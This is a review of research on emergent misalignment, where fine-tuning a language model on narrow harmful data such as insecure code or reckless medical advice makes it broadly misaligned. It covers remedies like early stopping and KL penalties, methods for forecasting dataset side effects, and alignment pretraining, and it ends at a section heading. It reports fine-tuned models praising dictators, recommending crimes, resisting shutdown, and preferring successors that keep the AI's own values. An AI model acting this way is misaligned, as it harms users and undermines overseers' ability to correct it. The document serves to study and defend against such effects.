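Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the flawed code as material for a security course.

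A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved as before would also have fitted the data, so the learner's inductive bias helped determine how far the behaviour spread. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who answered a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

### Narrow and general solutions

In a model with two weights, fine-tuning on the same data can spread harmfulness widely or hardly at all. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is s·g + m on medical questions and s·g on all others. The weight g controls harm in general, m controls harm in medicine only, and s is how strongly the starting model's answers depend on g. Fine-tuning uses only medical examples, with a target harmfulness of 1. Any weights with s·g + m = 1 fit perfectly, including the narrow solution g = 0, m = 1. Starting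 from g = m = 0, gradient descent moves g s times as far as m, so harmfulness outside medicine ends at s²/(1 + s²), which is close to 0 for small s and close to 1 for large s.

| s | Final g | Final m | Harm in medicine | Harm elsewhere | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

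The narrow solution requires a weight change of size 1 in every row, so gradient descent never reaches it. A designer has to know s to forecast the spread, but not to prevent it. Adding a penalty of ½λ(s·g)² on change outside medicine makes the narrow solution the only one with zero total loss, for any s and any positive λ.

Soligo and colleagues found that real models also have a narrow and a general solution. They created new harmful datasets that caused emergent misalignment more reliably than insecure code. Models fine-tuned on different datasets ended up with the same direction for general misalignment, meaning a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change the behaviour. Without a penalty, training led to this general solution. When Soligo and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the model's predictions elsewhere, the model learned to misbehave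 only within the task. They then compared the two solutions on three measures:

- Loss is the error on the fine-tuning data. The general solution reached a lower loss. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), who summarize this work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add that it needed a smaller change to the weights.
- Robustness to perturbation is how well a solution keeps working when something disturbs it. The general solution was more robust. The narrow one was fragile, and a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.
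- Influence in the pretraining data is how strongly a direction affects the model on the kind of text it first learned from. The general direction had more influence.

In the two-weight model, a large s produces the first of these results and would correspond to the third. A large s also makes the narrow solution fragile if the fit is still imperfect. Suppose s = 3, and the penalty has held g at 0 while m has reached only 0.8. If the penalty is then removed, gradient descent closes 90 percent of the remaining gap through g, which raises harm elsewhere to 0.18.

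Nadaf found signs of such a direction in a model before it had been misaligned. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to none, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned that behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

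Narrow fine-tuning can spread even when the training data is harmless. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small Google model, Gemma-2B, to assign colours to points based on their position and an accompanying word. The model did this perfectly for every category of word. They then trained it on a second dataset, which swapped the colours only for words about positive emotions. No example in that dataset showed that the old rule still held for other categories, such as animals or food. The model learned the swap, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

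### Twelve models and two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code as a control. Every fine-tuned model then completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The table shows how far each model's insecure-code version scored below its secure-code version. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions did not really differ. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a positive gap as emergent misalignment if p was below 0.05.

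| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Seeds with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | One |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | One |
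| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | One |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |
| Six others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.29 | −0.48 to 0.35 | None |

One of the six other models, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed. Two of the 12 models therefore showed the effect consistently.

The cutoff exaggerates the contrast for Llama-3.1-70B, since its first seed narrowly missed significance. But the gap was also twice as large with the second seed, and in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct it changed direction. A p-value from one pair of runs can show that those two trained models differ, but not that another pair would differ in the same way. If training misaligned a model in half of all runs, both seeds would show the effect a quarter of the time, and neither would a quarter of the time. The 12 models may therefore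 divide less neatly than the table suggests.

### Why other groups find the effect in smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and its size correlated with parameter count (r = 0.67 with GPT-4o included). They acknowledge that a few very large models may account for this correlation. Other groups regularly find emergent misalignment in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and sometimes in smaller ones.

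Much of the disagreement comes from the training data. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets of equal size. When trained on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 26 percent when trained on bad medical, legal or security advice. Nadaf's insecure-code runs on Qwen2.5-14B produced only 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, no more than runs on the version framed as educational. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became significantly misaligned. However, some of their test sentences concern human safety, so part of that result reflects the trained behaviour rather than its spread to new subjects.

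*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares more models and datasets using the same procedure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, they report (r′ − r)/(1 − r), the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is reported as 0.5.

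The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3-32B scored 0.197. Llama-3.3-70B, which had shown no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's test, had the second-highest average at 0.306. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

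The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its architecture. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In this model, LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism to pass information between tokens. LoRA therefore altered less of this model than of the others. If this explanation is right, a different fine-tuning method could produce misalignment in the same model from the same data.

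Learning rates make the studies harder to compare. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate using standard rules of thumb, while Domingues and colleagues used one rate for all eight models. Neither choice ensures that every model learns the harmful task equally well. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination with only one seed.

Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. The dataset, rather than a lasting change in the model, had caused the apparent resistance.

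### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested intermediate checkpoints from each run. They measured progress on the task as (S₀ − S)/(S₀ − S₁), where S₀, S and S₁ are the security of the model's code at the start, at the checkpoint and at the end. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure version did not score significantly below the secure one.

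| Model | Seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task by that point. A designer who wants insecure code without the wider misalignment could therefore often get it by stopping training early. The safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it came twice as late with one seed as with the other. No fixed stopping time would have worked well for every run, so the designer has to test the checkpoints.

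The 93 percent is probably somewhat optimistic. A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The search also worked backwards from the end of training, so it could accept a late checkpoint that passed by luck after earlier ones had failed.

Early stopping failed on the medical data. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39 percent of the reduction in training loss, and no model could reach 90 percent of the reduction before becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too similar to the harm their test measures for training to separate the two.

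Whether early stopping works can also depend on chance. Schreiber and Goldstein separately tested the truthfulness of the models trained on code. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93 percent of the task at its last safe checkpoint. With the other, it became less truthful before it had made any measurable progress. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 100 percent of the task at its last safe checkpoint with one seed and 6 percent with the other. Each model's two runs used the same data and differed only in the seed.

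A checkpoint that passes the test may still be easy to misalign. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models with prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36 percent) than to the fully trained one (74 percent). Across three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53 percent and about twice the secure-code version's rate. In Qwen, stopping early seems to have hidden much of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

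### Training loss and the original model

The late appearance of misalignment fits a pattern that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several datasets and found that, in most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. On a curve like this, halving the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much misalignment as halving it from 0.4 to 0.2. Much of the misalignment can therefore appear late in training, when the model already does the task well.

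Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different path through training could lead to a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, some lowering the learning rate smoothly and others raising and lowering it in cycles. They looked for a run that had a lower training loss than another and still gave better-aligned answers. On 24 questions about harmful subjects, the largest such alignment advantage was 14.4 points out of 100. With 320 questions it shrank to 1.5, so the larger figure was mostly noise. Changing the schedule apparently didn't change the kind of solution the model reached.

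The penalty Soligo and colleagues used did produce a narrow solution, because it changed what training rewarded. Zhang and colleagues tried schedules on only one model and dataset, though, and used LoRA in every run.

The original model's internal activity partly predicts where misalignment will appear. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activity on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning, and a simple statistical model could use it to explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterwards. The rest must depend partly on the fine-tuning data, since different datasets misaligned the same model on different questions. These predictions show which questions are more vulnerable, but not the overall rate of misalignment a new dataset will cause. Other researchers have tried to forecast that rate from how close the training data are to harmful behaviour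 in the model's representations.

How well the original model knows a task may also matter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on artificial tasks that each had two acceptable answers. They arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. The misaligned answers spread further to other domains if the model had learned the task well beforehand. For a hard task, including more misaligned answers in pretraining also increased the spread. The link between how well a model knows a task and how far the change spreads rests on only six tasks, but it is one possible reason larger models might be more vulnerable, since they tend to know more tasks well.

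Askin and colleagues found that, in language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, misalignment spread more readily across subjects than across types of request. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in others, but was less likely to misbehave when asked to critique a text. A designer who tests many subjects with only one type of request could therefore misjudge how far the misalignment has spread.

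### What the remedies require

Early stopping requires saved checkpoints, a control model and a test of general behaviour, but it doesn't require knowing how the model learns. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints during a run, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o at 3 percent of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task, and the gap in misalignment between it and the secure version fell by 76.5 percent. This took a single attempt but left almost a quarter of the misalignment.

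A penalty on change requires access to the original model. Kaczér and colleagues minimize

task loss + λ·KL(new model, original model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. They calculated it on the fine-tuning examples themselves and set λ to 0.1 after trying several values. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B then gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the fine-tuning subject.

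| Fine-tuning data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Within the subject, no penalty | Within the subject, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed over 90 percent of the general misalignment on every dataset, but it also removed between a third and almost two thirds of the trained behaviour. It can block harmless learning too. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, the model reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the new rules with ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed at 0 or 1 percent with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task, the penalty did no harm. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how far the new task is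 from what the model already does, or find out by trying.

Azarbal and colleagues instead applied the penalty to separate examples of good behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 of these examples to protect its behaviour elsewhere. Adding the examples to the training data helped only when they were given extra weight, which made the model worse at the task. Applying the penalty to them improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it. The penalty probably worked better because it preserves the probabilities the model gives to every alternative at each step, while ordinary training only teaches the model to reproduce 300 particular answers.

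Other remedies require knowing more about the model. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in 5 percent safe data. They chose data that deliberately misaligned copies of the model predicted much worse than the original did. Blocking features linked to misalignment requires first finding them inside the model, and even then *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment eventually returned when training continued. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, doesn't require finding these features, but it was less effective in Qwen2.5-7B than in a larger model from the same family.

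All the tests in these studies look for behaviour that researchers knew to check for only after 2025. A team that fine-tuned a model on insecure code before then could have saved every checkpoint and still stopped too late, because it had no reason to ask a coding model about dictators. A penalty on change is less vulnerable because it resists changes nobody has thought to test for. But its protection may not reach far beyond the examples used to calculate it. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on maths problems in which users who proposed an answer were always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers to the same kind of maths problem; only examples from that kind of problem did.

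## Forecasting the effects of training data before training

Early stopping and penalties on change act after fine-tuning has begun. A developer who could forecast that fine-tuning would produce a misaligned model could avoid creating it. Forecasts also test how well researchers understand the learner, because the results of training can prove a forecast wrong.

A forecaster can read the training data, inspect the model before it trains, or look at how other models changed after training on the same data. If reading the data were enough, the details of the model would matter little.

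Older methods trace a trained model's behaviour back to individual training examples. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, influence functions (Koh and Liang, 2017) and datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022), as earlier work on the problem.

An influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one example counted for slightly more or less, using the slope and curvature of the loss at those weights. Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is −(6 − 3)/3 = −1, which would bring the weight to 2, but retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimate gets better as the dataset grows and each example matters less.

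To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset. They then fit a formula that takes the list of examples in a subset and predicts how a model trained on that subset will respond to one test input. Because this method requires training first, it cannot forecast the effect of a dataset that no model has trained on.

### Reading the data

People are poor at predicting side effects from the data alone, at least when the effects are subtle. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 21 machine learning researchers looked at datasets that had changed a small model's behaviour and picked which of eight behaviours each one had caused. They were right 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because many datasets had caused several of the behaviours and any of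 these counted as correct. A frontier language model was right 86 percent of the time.

The language model's score is less impressive than it looks because it often predicted that a dataset would make the small model more likely to resist being shut down. About two thirds of the datasets did, so a forecaster who always gave that answer would have been right about as often as the researchers. If the only correct answer is the behaviour that Ye and colleagues intended each dataset to cause, the language model was right 57 percent of the time and the researchers 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Ye and colleagues looked for datasets with surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary data.

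Software can also search the data for things a model might learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026) use a model's internal features to find concepts that are more common in the preferred responses of a preference dataset than in the rejected ones. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to trick into harmful answers. The method lists effects to test for but doesn't give the probability of each.

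### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores forecasts of how fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. A forecaster receives a target model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode meaningfully more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 cases, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

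Each dataset contains 1,000 examples. Ten each show one flaw in one subject, such as overconfident financial forecasts, and six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real instruction datasets, and most of these have flawed examples mixed in at rates of 10, 25 or 50 percent.

To find out what training did, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning, and sampled 20 answers to each. Exactly one of the four options was misaligned. The failure mode counted as having emerged if the rise in misaligned answers was statistically significant and also larger than

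μ + K·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trained on the six harmless datasets. They set K separately for each model so that harmless data would rarely cross the threshold. If harmless training raised a rate by 0.5 points on average, with a σ of 0.4 and a K of 2, a dataset would have to raise it by more than 1.3 points.

The test cases paired the five strongest models with nine datasets, and Chen and colleagues fit their own forecaster without these models or datasets. The failure mode appeared in 95 of the 426 cases, or 22 percent.

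Their forecaster starts with a language model that examines the dataset and writes a report. A second model uses the report to score how strongly the data encourage each failure mode. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier cases, then combines four numbers:

- the score for the failure mode in question
- the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
- how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs
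- how often the target model already picks the misaligned answer

The main measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | What it knows about the dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Target model predicting its own behaviour | 100 examples | 0.45 |
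| Other language models, prompted directly | 100 examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open language model trained on earlier cases | 100 examples | 0.68 |
| Past frequency of the failure mode alone | Nothing | 0.71 |
| Language models shown weaker models' results | 100 examples and the results | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four-number forecaster | Scores based on a search of the whole dataset | 0.80 |

Frontier language models did worse than a forecaster that ignored the dataset and used only how often each failure mode had emerged before. That forecaster cannot help a developer choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the forecaster that ignored the dataset scored 0.5 and the four-number forecaster scored 0.79.

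The probabilities were informative but far from certain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The four-number forecaster scored 0.134, while a constant forecast of 25 percent, about the failure rate in the training cases, would have scored 0.174. Accuracy also depended on which models and datasets Chen and colleagues held out, with AUROC ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits.

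Showing three frontier language models how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset raised their AUROC from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results, and using more than about seven didn't help. Careful reading still did slightly better. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an AUROC of 0.785 when it received the four numbers instead and combined them without the fitted formula, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.206. Combining the four numbers with weaker models' results might work better than using either alone.

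The four-number forecaster uses very little knowledge of the target model. Three of its numbers are the same for every model. The fourth, how often the model already picks the misaligned answer, improved the forecasts only slightly, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once Chen and colleagues allowed for similarities between cases from the same dataset. They describe the forecaster as mainly estimating how hazardous a dataset is.

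The forecaster treats all models almost alike, which probably limits how accurate it can become. In the training cases, the choice of dataset accounted for 33 percent of the variation in outcomes and differences between models for 19 percent. Another 40 percent came from noise or from how particular models responded to particular datasets, and the forecaster cannot predict those responses.

### Using forecasts to clean a dataset

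Data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Chen and colleagues tested whether forecasts could help find the examples responsible. They started with 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset for training chatbots, all of which had passed content moderation. In each round, the forecaster predicted which failure modes would emerge, and a language model removed conversations that showed them. The process stopped when no predicted risk was higher than for harmless data. It removed 244 conversations, so for comparison they also removed 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failure modes and counting any decrease as zero.

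| Target model | All data | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | At most 0.02 points | At most 0.02 points | At most 0.02 points |

Forecast-based removal clearly helped only Qwen3.5-4B. For GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random worked better, and Chen and colleagues have not tested an explanation for this. They also had another AI system hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rate its behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most concerning. The average rating was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after forecast-based removal, a difference well within the noise.

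The original conversations contained little to remove. When 10 percent of the data consisted of sycophantic business advice, using the forecasts to remove data reduced the added misalignment by 26 percent in Qwen3.5-4B and 59 percent in Nemotron. So the forecasts seem more useful for cleaning data with a substantial flaw than for improving data that is already mostly harmless.

### Measuring distance inside the model

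Inspecting the target model can show how it represents the data, which reading the data cannot. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use this to forecast which questions will get harmful answers after a narrow, harmful fine-tune. Their method has five steps:

1. Before the fine-tuning, run the model on the training prompts and record its internal activity at the last token of each prompt, in one of the middle layers. This gives a long list of numbers for each prompt.
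2. Average the lists to get μ, the centre of the training data.
3. Record the same kind of list, a, for each test prompt and calculate its distance from the centre as 1 − (a·μ)/(‖a‖·‖μ‖). The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
4. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts, and have another language model score their harmfulness from 0 to 100.
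5. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into groups of up to 20, and compare each group's distance with its average harmfulness.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and two training prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 3). The centre is then (2, 2). A test prompt at (4, 3) has a distance of 0.01 from the centre, and one at (0, 5) has a distance of 0.29. The method predicts a more harmful answer to the first test prompt.

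Li and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of six models and four harmful datasets, using 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness, which compares their rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73. It was only −0.07 in the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

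The method would probably forecast less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after training, although the correlation was also negative at many other layers. Grouping the prompts also averages out much of the variation between individual questions. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For Google's Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance reversed the correlation's sign, because that distance mostly reflected how large the numbers in each list were.

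Ranking questions is also easier than predicting how much harm there will be. If four groups of questions, from nearest to farthest, have harmfulness scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, the correlation with distance is −1. It is still −1 if the scores are 8, 6, 4 and 2. A developer could use the ranking to choose which questions to test first, but not to decide whether a dataset is safe to train on.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed questions individually rather than in groups. Their measurements of activity before training explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.7. But they had to fit their statistical model to the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, while the distance method needs no answers from the fine-tuned model once the layer is chosen.

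Distance can predict the effects of differences in subject but not of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight questions. The choice of tokens could change the average harmfulness of the answers to the same question by more than 50 points. In the three models they checked, the correlation between these changes and distance was only −0.06 to −0.12.

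### The format of the data

A dataset's format can affect how far misalignment spreads even when its content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example by turning a wrong answer about blood donation into a function that returned it. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and rewrote insecure code as advice. In the models they tested, the code versions produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. This may partly explain why insecure code misaligns smaller models less reliably than bad medical advice does. A forecaster who judged only how harmful the content was would miss this effect.

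The general direction of misalignment that these datasets produce can also differ with their format. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Blocking the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but blocking the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. A developer who blocks a direction measured on one dataset could therefore make a model trained on another dataset more misaligned.

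### Predicting the size of a change

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how much training will change a behaviour. They average the model's activity on the training data, multiply the average by a number α, and add the result to the model's activity while it answers test questions. The model's answers serve as a forecast of what training would do, without any change to the weights. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite before and after training on a dataset that Wang and colleagues built to promote it.

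| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so a developer who had to choose α in advance would probably do worse. A larger α could not have fixed the Reagan forecast, because the model's answers became nonsense when α reached about 3.

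### Side effects of training on good values

Training on desirable behaviour also has side effects, and Liu and colleagues tried to forecast them. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and answering without moralizing. They trained four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 49 of these values, one value at a time, once with example responses and once with pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

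After each run, they measured how well the model followed all 66 values in situations where two values conflicted. Like Domingues and colleagues, they recorded a rise in a score as a share of the largest possible rise. They treated falls the same way, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. Each combination of base model and training method produced a 49-by-66 table of effects to predict.

Before training the model, Liu and colleagues compared its activity on responses that followed each value with its activity on responses that violated it. If the differences for two values were similar, they predicted that training on one would strengthen the other. They chose which layer to measure by how well they could steer the model with it on separate questions, so they did not need to see the training outcomes first.

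The best methods of this kind had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric and training on one value may affect a second differently than training on the second affects the first. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Still, the result for descriptions suggests that designers who choose values by their meaning will have almost no idea which ones will reinforce each other in training.

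A designer may be able to take these measurements from a different model than the one they plan to train. Liu and colleagues compared the patterns of similarity between values across different models and training methods, and found an average correlation of 0.84.

The same measurements also helped predict how robust training on several values would be. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then added a message opposing those values to each trained model's conversations. Models trained on sets of more similar values were more likely to keep following them after the message, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

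## Choosing training data with and without a model of the learner

Forecasting predicts the behaviour a dataset will produce, while data curation starts with a desired behaviour and looks for data that will produce it. Some curation methods assume little about the learner, and others use a small model in place of a large one. The most ambitious method measures how a network's internal structures respond to each kind of example and uses those measurements to calculate the training data, much as the teacher in machine teaching works backwards through the learner's algorithm.

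### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Alignment pretraining assumes only that a language model acting as an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems described in its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model used this data unchanged, and another used a version without most of the text about AI. The other two also received synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, and these documents made up about 1 percent of their data. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

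The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one that keeps the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

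| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column shows that the benefit extended to situations the documents did not cover. But every question had two written options, and choosing between them is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

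All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged data chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents, and the model trained with added aligned text chose it 9 percent of the time. Most of the difference between them therefore remained after post-training. The safety examples in post-training were mainly about refusing harmful requests, so examples about deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

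The added text lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49 to 45 percent. Adding it only near the end of base training lowered the score by 2 points. Using it only in the last 1 percent of base training required about a tenth as much synthetic text and worked almost as well, though misaligned choices were 2 points more common after post-training.

Some results were harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI was better aligned than the one trained on unchanged data. Alignment pretraining also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data, so they could not check how much these results depend on the random seed.

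### Ranking datasets with small models

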